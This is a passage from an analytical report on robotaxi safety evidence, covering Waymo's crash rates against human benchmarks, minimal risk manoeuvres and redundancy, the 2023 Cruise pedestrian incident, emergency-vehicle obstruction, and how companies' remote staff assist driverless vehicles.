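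Assessors can also reduce the road miles they need by including what they already know. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) presented a new variant of conservative Bayesian inference, an existing method for doing this cautiously. An assessor might begin 80% confident, from design reviews and earlier tests, that the failure rate is below some level. The method takes the least favourable probability distribution that fits this belief and updates it with the evidence from the road miles. A regulator who accepts the result must also accept the initial 80%. That is easier if the confidence comes from a simple part of the vehicle that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as a separate safe-stopping system, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) suggests.

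### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the best-documented driverless fleet. Its first peer-reviewed analysis covered 7.1 million miles, and *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, later covered 56.7 million. Waymo has since used the same methods to publish figures for 271.3 million miles up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. All these miles were "rider-only", meaning no human driver was in the vehicle.

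The human benchmark comes from police crash records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights it towards the districts where its cars drive most. The table compares the crashes Waymo's vehicles had with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance, regardless of fault. The intervals are calculated from the rounded counts using the exact Poisson method and assume no uncertainty in the human benchmark.

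| Outcome | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% | 74% to 94% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% | 63% to 92% |
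| Head-on crash with airbag deployment | 13 | 9 | 31% | 68% lower to 31% higher |

Chance cannot explain the differences in the first six rows. On the streets where these vehicles drove, they had far fewer injury crashes than the average human driver, and fewer serious ones. There were too few head-on crashes to support a conclusion. Some of the results for individual cities are also weak. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance. By the rule of three, having no crashes is little evidence of a reduction unless the human benchmark predicts at least three.

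Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. At least two people died in crashes involving its driverless vehicles during the period. In January 2025, a speeding Tesla in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, according to Humanoid Liability, an online incident tracker. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo and was thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026).

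At the national rate, there would be about three deaths in 271 million miles. Two deaths are consistent with a true rate from a twelfth of the national rate to more than twice it. The comparison is rough because the national rate includes freeways and country roads and counts deaths rather than vehicles in fatal crashes. A third death, in Dallas in August 2026, falls outside the period and cities that the published data cover. A car struck a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

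None of these three accounts describes a Waymo driving into someone, which is encouraging. A fair comparison must still include these cases, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit by someone else.

Waymo's own researchers produced most of these analyses. A defender of the company's record, quoted in The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, agreed that outsiders should do more of the evaluation. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, published an outside evaluation, *Rise of the machines*. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read hundreds of crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged which incidents a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found that Waymo's driverless vehicles had 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers. The estimate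 is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, so allowing for chance alone gives a range of roughly 59% to 75%.

The IIHS analysis is independent, but it relies on crash reports and mileage figures that Waymo provided. Waymo is unlikely to have systematically hidden serious crashes, because hiding an injury crash would violate a federal reporting order and serious crashes on city streets usually have witnesses.

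Other companies' records support much weaker conclusions. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that Waymo's competitors do not publish their driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Understanding AI reports that Tesla withholds the descriptions of its crashes. It also reports that China's Apollo Go has announced more than 118 million driverless miles, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. Waymo's record can't establish the safety of a newly approved vehicle from another manufacturer.

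### A record of vehicles with support

All of Waymo's driverless miles were driven by vehicles that could call a remote assistant, so the crash rates measure the automated driving system (ADS) and its remote support together. Waymo says remote assistance is part of the reason it has been able to expand safely.

The record does show that nobody had to watch each vehicle continuously to achieve these rates. Waymo (2026) says that its fleet drives more than four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour. Divided among the roughly 70 assistants it has reported having on duty at a time, that is 340 miles of driving per assistant per hour. At 30 km/h, each assistant would have had about 18 moving vehicles to watch at once, too many for one person to supervise in real time.

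These figures don't show how much the assistants contributed to safety. Measuring that would require a similar fleet that drove without them, and no such fleet has published its results. The federal crash reports don't show it either. Teoh and colleagues found that the reports listed the vehicle's operator as "none" for every driverless Waymo crash, while those for every driverless Cruise crash listed a remote person, using an entry that doesn't distinguish advice from driving. The companies evidently filled in the same field differently.

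The same gap prevents a direct test of supervision. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that IIHS judged reportable, 25 happened while a person was supervising the automation. Waymo publishes mileage only for its driverless operation, so a supervised crash rate cannot be calculated and compared with the driverless rate. Even with the supervised mileage, the comparison would be difficult because companies tend to use safety drivers where they trust the software least.

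Waymo's comparison also omits some crashes that bear on the need for human help. It counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo vehicle, because police records do not list untouched vehicles. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge that it was not qualified to use, and it stopped in the right-hand lane. More than two minutes later, an SUV trying to get around the Waymo hit a pickup truck instead, and the truck crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet, according to Understanding AI. Nothing touched the Waymo. The rule also excludes crashes that human drivers cause without being hit, but it would hide a difference if driverless vehicles stop in dangerous places more often than human drivers do.

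### Which human drivers to compare with

Critics can reasonably ask how Waymo compares with the competent and careful driver in the UN rules, a stricter standard than the average driver. Waymo says that careful drivers' crash rate can't be calculated because nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. But Waymo's rate is far enough below the average to allow a partial answer. If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64% below theirs. To do better than Waymo, they would need a rate less than a fifth of the average, which seems unlikely because the measure includes crashes other people cause.

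Newer human-driven cars are another possible benchmark, because they have better brakes and warning systems. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in this study, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. Newer vehicles therefore explain very little of the gap between Waymo and the general driving population.

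Professional drivers are harder to assess because public data on them is lacking. Impact NYC reported that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire fleet but a significantly higher rate of serious or fatal ones. Miller (2026), who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says the second finding is wrong. It is hard to accept given Waymo's current count of three such crashes, because the difference would be statistically significant only if the for-hire fleet's rate were below about 0.2 per 100 million miles, a fifth of the national rate for deaths alone. Impact NYC and Miller may define a serious crash differently, and figures from different cities are a poor basis for the comparison.

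The location of the benchmark matters more. For San Francisco, Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes, while IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes. These figures use different human benchmarks as well as different outcomes. Waymo adjusts its benchmark for the districts where it drives, which gives a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco, against 2.49 in Los Angeles. IIHS averaged over the whole urbanised area, including quieter streets where human drivers crash less. The IIHS figure understates Waymo's advantage if Waymo's cars spend most of their time in the busiest districts, and Waymo's figure overstates it if the company's model adjusts too far. Both estimates favour Waymo, but quoting a single percentage for San Francisco means choosing between these assumptions.

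Human drivers also fail to report many crashes, while a company like Waymo has to report very minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the human rate for injury crashes, assuming that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, the human benchmark falls from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 is still 74% lower. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries do not include the correction.

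A robotaxi on its way to collect a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, which can artificially lower the injury rate (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). But airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo reports the same 82% reduction for crashes with an airbag deployment as for those with an injury. Empty cars can therefore account for only a small part of the reduction in injury crashes.

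An overall average may still hide weaknesses. Gizmodo describes a study that matched crashes of automated vehicles with crashes of human-driven ones. It found automated vehicles generally safer, but 5.25 times as likely to crash at dawn and dusk and 1.98 times as likely when turning. Waymo's later figures are somewhat reassuring about junctions, where its vehicles had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against a benchmark of 404. The figures don't cover dawn and dusk separately, because the human mileage data are annual averages that don't record the time of day.

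### New cities, new weather and new software

The rule of three assumes a constant rate, which in practice means the same vehicle in the same conditions. Waymo's five cities get almost no snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo's comparison with human drivers also excludes freeways, where 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes occur, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

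Safety evidence from one setting can be used in another, but it may be worth less than people expect. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a vehicle that has driven in a city in winter and whose operator wants to make a claim about its safety in summer. The paper assumes 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under its cautious method, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replaced only about 120 summer ones. Additional winter driving added less and less, because it could not remove the doubt about whether summer was as safe.

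Their example moves from a harder season to an easier one. A robotaxi company that expands from Phoenix to a snowy city does the opposite, so it can't assume that the new conditions are no worse. It needs evidence from snow, however many dry miles it has driven. The case for carrying evidence over to a city with similar weather and streets is much stronger, and Waymo's results support it. In Atlanta, one of its newer cities, Waymo reported a statistically significant 86% reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million miles. Early results can also look misleadingly bad. IIHS found a crash rate in Austin 4% above the human rate, based on very few miles, whereas Waymo's injury rate there is now 84% below its benchmark after 21 million miles.

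Software changes raise a similar difficulty, since many of the 271 million miles were driven on versions no longer in use. Waymo's total was 170.7 million at the end of 2025, so 37% of the miles come from the first half of 2026, and the average is weighted towards recent software. But no single version has enough miles to establish the rates of rarer outcomes. At four million miles a week, a version in service for six weeks covers 24 million miles. Over that distance, human drivers would have on average about 90 injury crashes, five of them serious, and 0.25 deaths. Six weeks of data would reveal a large rise in injuries and might reveal a large rise in serious crashes, but would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

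Waymo replies that safety researchers routinely group versions together, and that every release must pass the company's own assessment before it carries passengers. The crash record partly supports this reply. Injury crashes were 80% below the benchmark after 7.1 million miles and are 82% below it now, after many releases and several new cities. This is good evidence that Waymo's process for approving software works, which is what an authority would most like to know, but it is weaker evidence that the next release will be safe.

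Formal methods do not yet close this gap. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues held the software fixed in their example and left changes to it for later work. Meanwhile, a company can release a new version to a few vehicles first and add more as the miles accumulate. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method that ties each stage of deployment to a cautious prediction of safe driving, so the fleet is small when uncertainty is greatest.

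### Faults shared by a whole fleet

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but robotaxis in one fleet share software, maps, servers and phone networks, so one fault can affect all of them at once. In April 2026 Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some of them on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed, according to Understanding AI. The power outage that left Waymo vehicles stopped in San Francisco's intersections had a similar effect, though the cause was external.

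Faults that strike the whole fleet at once break the assumption that crashes are independent, so total mileage overstates the evidence about them. A thousand vehicles driving for a day provide a thousand vehicle-days of evidence about ordinary mistakes, but only one day of evidence about a fleet-wide fault. If a fleet has run for five years without a fleet-wide failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.6 such failures per year, or six every ten years, regardless of how many vehicles it ran.

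Crash figures could miss a rare fault that kills many people at once. Waymo's fleet now drives about 208 million miles a year, and at the national rate, 2.3 deaths would be expected over that distance. A fault that killed 23 people once every ten years, on average, would match that rate by itself. There would be a 61% chance that it didn't appear in five years of driving.

Nobody has evidence that a fault of this severity exists in any robotaxi. In Wuhan and San Francisco the vehicles stopped, which is much less dangerous than if they had all begun to ignore red lights. A company can also limit shared faults by introducing updates gradually and by giving the braking system independent software. Once it finds a fault, it can correct the whole fleet through a recall, which no one can do with human drivers. But these are arguments about design and organisation, and a safety case has to include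 them separately. The millions of miles in the crash tables are very informative about everyday driving but add very little to these arguments.

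## What the vehicle does when it cannot continue

When a Level 4 vehicle has no safety driver, the ADS must detect that it cannot continue and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition. Crash figures are a poor measure of how well this works because they omit vehicles that stop in a bad place without causing a crash.

### From fault to standstill

Under the European Commission's approval rules, the ADS checks its own components while driving and compares the rain, fog, light and lane markings around it with the limits of its ODD. It may drive on with a minor fault if it can still do so safely. If it can no longer perform the whole dynamic driving task, or reaches the edge of its ODD, it must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre. It warns the passengers, other road users and any remote operator, then slows to a halt in the safest possible place, given the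 traffic and the road.

Unless the failure is severe, the ADS should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s². At that rate, a vehicle needs 3.5 seconds and 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and 6.9 seconds and 96 metres from 100 km/h. Reaching a lay-by may take a minute or more. The ADS has to keep detecting obstacles, steering and braking until the vehicle stops, even though something has failed.

*Intelligent transport systems* (ISO 23793-1, 2024) describes the aim of the manoeuvre as stopping in the safest achievable way, not as quickly as possible. The manoeuvre may break traffic rules, for example by ending in a live lane. The standard does not cover how an ADS detects a failure or decides to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes. But the manoeuvre depends on that detection, so a robotaxi that mistakes a closed lane for an open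 one never begins it.

ISO also excludes from the minimal risk condition temporary stops during which the ADS can still drive within its ODD. A robotaxi that stops at traffic cones to ask a remote assistant for advice may therefore be in normal operation, so rules about leaving a minimal risk condition would not apply to it, even though the two kinds of stop would look the same to drivers waiting behind it.

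### Choosing where to stop

ISO distinguishes between a straight stop, a stop in the lane and a stop on the road shoulder. Draft guidance for the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, also mentions leaving the highway or driving to the nearest parking spot. A damaged vehicle generally has to do more to reach the better stopping places.

| Place | What must still work | Main drawback |
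|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Brakes | On a bend, the vehicle leaves its lane |
| In the lane | Brakes, steering and detection of the lane | The vehicle blocks the lane, and traffic approaches from behind |
| On the shoulder | The same, and detection of traffic beside and behind | The road may have no shoulder, or another vehicle may be on it |
| At a refuge, such as a parking space | Nearly everything, for as long as the drive takes | The vehicle drives further with a fault |

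The danger of stopping in a lane depends heavily on the speed of other traffic. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h on a city street, but 143 metres from 120 km/h on a motorway. If the stopped vehicle comes into view 100 metres ahead, only the city driver can stop in time. City drivers also expect to find stationary cars in their way.

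The definition of a minimal risk condition leaves open how good the stopping place must be. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) distinguishes an "attainable" condition from an "expected" one. The attainable condition is the best stop the vehicle's ADS can manage. The expected condition is the best stop given the road and the state of the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for limits in the ADS. Suppose a car has working brakes and steering and an empty shoulder beside it, but its ADS cannot change lanes after losing one sensor. The attainable condition is then a stop in the lane, and the expected condition is a stop on the shoulder. SAE International's definition corresponds to the attainable condition, so a manufacturer could satisfy it with an ADS that never pulls over. The EU's phrase "safest possible place" is closer to the expected condition, although the EU rules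 allow for reduced braking or steering.

A vehicle may need several fallback options because different failures leave it with different abilities. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) call for a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions. *Automated vehicles: Challenging transition from Minimal Risk Condition* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) examines what happens after the vehicle has stopped. According to Kröger and Brettin, Gyllenhammar and colleagues judge a stop by how often the vehicle makes one, how risky its position is and how quickly someone resolves the situation.

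These three factors can matter more than where the vehicle stops. A vehicle that stops in its lane once every 10,000 km and waits two minutes for help is stopped for two minutes over that distance. One that always reaches the shoulder, but stops once every 2,000 km and waits half an hour, is stopped for 150 minutes. Even if a minute in the lane is 20 times as dangerous as a minute on the shoulder, the second vehicle runs nearly four times the risk. A company could reduce that risk by making the ADS more reliable or by sending help sooner.

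### Spare brakes, steering, power and computers

In an ordinary car, the driver is part of the backup equipment. If the power assistance fails, a hard push on the pedal can still work the brakes, and turning the wheel still steers the car, with more effort. An empty vehicle has nobody to push or turn anything, so its designers have to provide a second way of performing each function:

- For braking, a second unit that can slow the vehicle when the main one fails, and a parking brake to hold it still.
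- For steering, a second motor, or a second set of windings in the same motor, with its own electronics.
- For power, a second supply, separated so that a short circuit in one does not drain the other.
- For computing, a second computer, often simpler than the first, with access to enough sensors to follow a lane and stop.

Regulators are adapting older equipment rules to vehicles with no driver. A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R13* (2026) would set requirements for the service, secondary and parking brakes of vehicles with an ADS.

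The backup usually has to last only until the vehicle has stopped, so it is very unlikely to fail in that time if failures are independent. Suppose each of two power supplies fails once in 100,000 hours, and the vehicle needs one minute to stop safely after the first failure. With independent failures, the vehicle loses both supplies before it has stopped about once in 300 billion hours. But if one in 100 of each supply's failures has a cause that disables both, such as water in a shared compartment, the vehicle loses all power about once in ten million hours, 30,000 times as often.

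Adding a third identical supply would do little about the water. Kröger and Brettin recommend using different designs for the duplicate parts. They point to nuclear power stations, where engineers found that adding more emergency generators could not achieve extremely low failure rates unless the generators also differed from one another. For the same reason, two computers running the same faulty program offer no protection against its errors.

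If every backup fails, the last resort is what ISO calls a failure mitigation strategy, a vehicle function separate from the ADS. It brings the vehicle to a controlled stop along its path when the ADS can no longer control it.

A remote supervisor is a poor substitute for redundant equipment. A power failure that disables the brakes may also cut the supervisor's connection, and a command to brake is useless if the brakes cannot respond. A safety driver in the vehicle could still help if the brake pedal worked. A vehicle without a safety driver therefore needs redundant equipment, whatever the law requires of remote supervisors.

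### Getting out of the stopped state

Kröger and Brettin study what happens after a vehicle has stopped and still has to go somewhere. Most earlier research and regulation cover events only up to the stop. The study deals with privately owned cars, not robotaxi fleets, and relies on expert judgement instead of records of real stops.

One list groups nearly 30 causes of a minimal risk manoeuvre into three classes. The largest class covers failures to drive within the ODD, which may result from a crash, a sensor fault, a lost radio connection, flash ice or roadworks. Another covers the limits of the ODD, including wrong road markings and sensors that no longer give reliable information. The third was added for causes that the designers did not consider, such as an extremely improbable combination of events or bad behaviour by passengers.

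What should happen next depends on why the car stopped. A car stopped by a cloudburst may be able to continue as soon as the rain stops. A car that has lost one of its two power supplies won't recover by waiting, but it may still be able to use the other to drive slowly to an exit. The operator has to decide whether to return the car to traffic, leave it where it is, or let it "limp" to a better place. Moving it can make matters worse, because the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into the next lane, and other drivers may not expect a stationary car to set off.

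The authors and other experts examined these choices in two brainstorming sessions of at most eight people each, where they drew "scenario trees" for five of the causes. Each tree starts with one cause and branches at yes-or-no questions. For a failed power supply, the questions might include whether the backup has taken over, whether the car has reached the shoulder and whether the operator can still see the car's surroundings. Each path ends in an outcome, such as a return to traffic or a wait for recovery.

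In most of the cases examined, the car could begin the manoeuvre and stop safely. Many paths then led to a temporary return to traffic, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. In some, the operator had to either leave the car in an unacceptable place or take an unacceptable risk by moving it. In other cases, the car would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits, and the paper raises the question of whether these call for continuous external monitoring. The trees assign no probabilities, so they show only that such outcomes are conceivable, not how common they are.

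The authors propose avoiding some of these dilemmas by limiting the ODD to roads where the car can make an acceptable stop. A car might be able to drive through a long tunnel with no shoulder but have no good place to stop if it broke down there, so they would exclude the tunnel from its ODD. This would reduce the need for rescue but also shrink the service area.

### What the rules require before a vehicle moves again

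Kröger and Brettin find that regulators have described how the vehicle should stop in much more detail than how it should leave its minimal risk condition. EU law requires confirmation that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone before the vehicle does so. They object that the law does not explain what to do if the cause remains, or how to treat a partial failure. The manufacturer has to cover these cases in the operating manual.

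The gap is slightly narrower than they suggest. The EU rules allow an operator to ask the ADS to move a stopped vehicle to a better location nearby at up to 6 km/h, using whatever abilities it has left. At that speed, a robotaxi could travel 100 metres in a minute, which might get it out of a junction, but it would need 20 minutes to reach a motorway exit two kilometres away. The regulation does not explain how this fits with its requirement that the cause of the stop be gone before the vehicle leaves its stopped state.

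There is also no single answer to whether a human must take part. Kröger and Brettin cite ISO 23793-1 as always requiring human interaction before operation resumes. This is consistent with the standard's general description of the manoeuvre, according to which the ADS "cannot automatically return to a normal state" once the manoeuvre begins. That sentence does not specify what the person has to check or whether pressing a button would be enough.

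EU law is less strict. It allows confirmation by "self-checks of the ADS or/and" an operator, so self-checks alone appear to suffice. An ISO standard binds a manufacturer only if a law or contract adopts it, so the ISO provision that Kröger and Brettin cite supports human involvement as good practice but does not create a general legal duty.

Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment for cars that park themselves, a car that appears to have left its ODD because of a positioning error may continue as soon as the ADS confirms that it has not left. Recognised damage or misuse must lead directly to a minimal risk condition, which the car may leave if a driver takes over manually.

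The UN rules use the term "mitigated risk condition", which does not imply that the remaining risk is as low as possible. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UK submitted a paper to the UN working group in September 2026 on questions the rules leave open, including how to define and assess the stopped state and what obligations follow it.

Kröger and Brettin conclude that outside help is indispensable, at least while automated vehicles are coming into use. Their long list of causes makes this plausible, at least if a stranded car is to get moving again soon. They think better sensors, more redundancy and automatic health checks could later take over much of the operator's work, but they expect some uncertainty to remain. The operator's job is hard because the operator sees the scene mainly through the car's own sensors, which may be the parts that failed.

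### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian on a crossing in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked hard and moved to the right but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet (six metres), but she survived.

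Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), filed with NHTSA, explains the second movement. After a collision, the software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it in place, depending on where the impact was and how severe it seemed. It wrongly classified this collision as a side impact and started to pull the car over. The engineering firm Exponent found that the software had also failed to detect the woman's location and had misjudged the car's own position, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

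Pulling over is often the right choice after a minor bump, because it gets the car out of the way of other traffic. Here it caused harm because the ADS had misidentified what happened. Self-checks of the brakes and steering would not have revealed the error. The EU rule on resuming normal operation after an accident might not have prevented the harm either, since pulling over can count as part of reaching a safe stop.

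The fault affected 950 units of the driverless software, and Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. Testing was unlikely to expose the fault by chance. This was the first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving by Cruise's vehicles, according to the report that Cruise and General Motors commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel (Cruise, 2024).

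The same report contains limited evidence about Cruise's remote staff. In an internal interview, one remote assistance operator described seeing the pedestrian thrown onto the car and hearing the bumps. Another said the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel could not question either of them, so these accounts come from a Cruise employee's notes. If they are accurate, remote staff could see the accident but did not stop the car's second movement. They had very little time, because even at walking pace a car covers 20 feet in less than five seconds.

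A remote worker would have had a much better chance of noticing a person under the car if the car had stayed still after its first stop until someone examined the camera images. The worker might still have missed the person, so a company would need to show that its cameras cover the area under the car or send somebody to look.

### Blocking fire engines and ambulances

The definition of a minimal risk condition omits the harm a stationary vehicle does by blocking the way. This harm can be serious when a fire engine or ambulance needs to pass.

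Early one morning in April 2022, a San Francisco fire engine on its way to a fire moved into the oncoming lane to pass a double-parked rubbish lorry. A driverless Cruise car in that lane stopped and stayed there, blocking the engine until the lorry's driver ran back and moved the lorry. City officials told state regulators that the incident had slowed the response to a fire that caused injuries and property damage.

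By August 2023, the San Francisco Fire Department had counted 55 cases that year in which driverless cars interfered with its work. The total included cars that drove into emergency scenes, so it overstates the number of blocked fire engines. That month, the department reported that two stopped Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise disputed this, saying its footage showed the ambulance had room to pass.

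The problem continued after Cruise withdrew from San Francisco's streets. Texas tightened its rules after robotaxis blocked first responders there (EMS1, *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents*, 2026). Waymo's cars also stopped in San Francisco intersections during the power outage.

These cases show that obstruction happens, but not how its frequency has changed or how robotaxis compare with human drivers, who also block fire engines. The federal reporting order covers crashes, so a robotaxi that delays an ambulance without a crash need not appear in the federal data. The UN rules have a similar gap, since SAE International has pointed out that they do not require a report when a vehicle reaches its stopped state in an unsafe place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer could therefore record a manoeuvre as successful even when a fire crew has recorded the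 same stop as an obstruction.

### Preventing a crash or ending a standstill

Someone on call would respond too late to prevent a crash that the ADS has not predicted, but can get a stopped vehicle moving again after understanding the scene and finding a way out. If the vehicle has lost power or its connection, that person may also have to travel to it.

Most of the evidence about stranded vehicles supports having someone available to get them moving again. Continuous monitoring would have helped little with the car in front of the fire engine, because the car had already stopped without hitting anything. The fire crew needed someone who answered quickly and could get the car to reverse. A company that keeps assistants on call but lets emergency crews wait ten minutes has not met that need, even if its vehicles never crash.

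The Cruise collision involved both needs, because the vehicle had stopped but could still cause further injury. Designers can give the human more time by making the ADS keep the vehicle still after any possible contact with a person until someone has checked. A worker on call can then do a job that would otherwise require someone to watch constantly and react very quickly. Staying still can be dangerous on a motorway or if the vehicle is on fire, so the manufacturer would have to allow for exceptions.

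## How remote staff support driverless vehicles

A stuck vehicle gets help only if its request reaches someone who is free to answer. Most public information about remote support in the United States dates from early 2026, when Senator Edward Markey sent questions to seven companies. Aurora (2026), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all replied by letter, some in more detail than others.

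### One request from start to finish

When a robotaxi reaches traffic cones and cannot determine which lane is closed, its automated driving system (ADS) can send a request for help. The ADS keeps control of the vehicle while it waits. Waymo's software passes the request to an available agent whom the company has certified for that type of question. Waymo's letter to Senator Markey lists tasks ranging from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The ADS may also request more context when it is confident enough to proceed without it.

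The agent then needs to see the street. Zoox shows its remote staff what the ADS detects by sight and sound, along with its planned action. A Motional vehicle sends a proposed plan with its request, and the agent can access the exterior cameras and sensors but not those in the cabin. Shi and colleagues point out that software can modify the sensor data before displaying it, so the agent may not see exactly what the cameras recorded.

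The agent may approve the vehicle's plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. The ADS checks the agent's response against what its sensors detect at that moment, and can act on it, wait or reject it. In one of Waymo's published videos, the car waits to take a suggested route because a cyclist is about to cross it. Once the road clears, the car backs up to make space, the agent proposes rejoining the road, and the car does so. Once the problem is solved, the agent returns to the pool to wait for another vehicle's request. If nobody can solve the problem remotely, a company may have to send someone to the vehicle.

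Waymo reports that the exchange takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. If an agent in the Philippines answers in five seconds, network delay in both directions takes up about half a second, and the agent uses most of the rest to look and decide. According to Waymo, the ADS resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

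The ADS can check an answer only against what it can recognise. It can detect a cyclist in the proposed path, but if it asked for help because it didn't understand a sign or signal, the ADS may be unable to tell that the agent has misread it. All seven companies assured Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, citing a federal investigation of a Waymo that passed a stopped school bus after a remote worker gave it wrong information.

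### Why delay matters more in remote driving

In remote driving, a human steers and brakes using delayed video, and the vehicle carries out each command after a further delay. If the total delay is *τ* and the speed is *v*, the vehicle travels a distance of *vτ* before it responds to anything the driver sees. At 50 km/h with a delay of 300 milliseconds, this is 4.2 metres. The delay also worsens steering, because a driver who doesn't yet see the effect of a correction tends to add more and then has to steer back.

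A remote assistant's answer can arrive late without this effect, because the ADS steers and brakes using its own sensors. The extra 100 milliseconds of delay to the Philippines would matter very little to an assistant choosing between two lanes for a stopped car, though it would matter a great deal to someone trying to brake remotely for a child.

A Swiss project tested how much delay remote drivers can handle. Sauvain interviewed its leaders, Roland Scherwey and Raphael Murri, for *When no one is behind the wheel*. Remote operators drove two automated vehicles, including a delivery vehicle from the Swiss company LOXO, through slalom and parking tests. They judged delays of up to 850 milliseconds workable at 6 km/h or less. At 1,000 to 1,250 milliseconds they could still manoeuvre, but had to concentrate harder.

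In 850 milliseconds, a vehicle travels 1.4 metres at 6 km/h and 11.8 metres at 50 km/h. The result therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic, and the project leaders said that no tested concept existed for this kind of remote driving at higher speeds. They intend remote driving for vehicles that are stuck and cannot free themselves. In one test, the vehicles braked for harmless objects such as branches and plastic bags, and the remote driver either steered round the object or drove over it at less than 1 km/h.

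Hans and Walter (2025), in *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving*, argue that remote driving can do more than remote assistance. They consider a driverless truck that travels mainly on motorways between two depots. If roadworks have replaced the lane markings for several miles, a remote driver could take over before the truck arrives and drive it through. An assistant, they argue, can help only after the truck has stopped, which may itself disrupt traffic. They concede that remote driving needs a much better network, so gaps in coverage would split up the area where it can be used. They prefer remote assistance for weigh stations and tolls, where the truck is stationary anyway and the difficulty is understanding the staff.

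Their comparison is based on reasoning about use cases, not on trials, and Hans works for Vay, a company that sells remote driving. The point about stopping still holds in many cases, since Motional reports that its vehicles are typically stationary or moving very slowly when an agent helps them. But a remote driver can avoid that stop only by taking over at speed, when delay is most dangerous.

### What the companies have disclosed

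The table combines the companies' letters with figures they later gave Markey's office. Delays are one-way.

| Company | Where remote staff work | Can they move the vehicle directly? | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines | Only with a 2 mph tool for clearing a lane, so far unused outside training | Median 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad |
| Tesla | Texas, California | Yes, as a last resort, at up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
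| Zoox | United States | No | 333 ms at worst |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |

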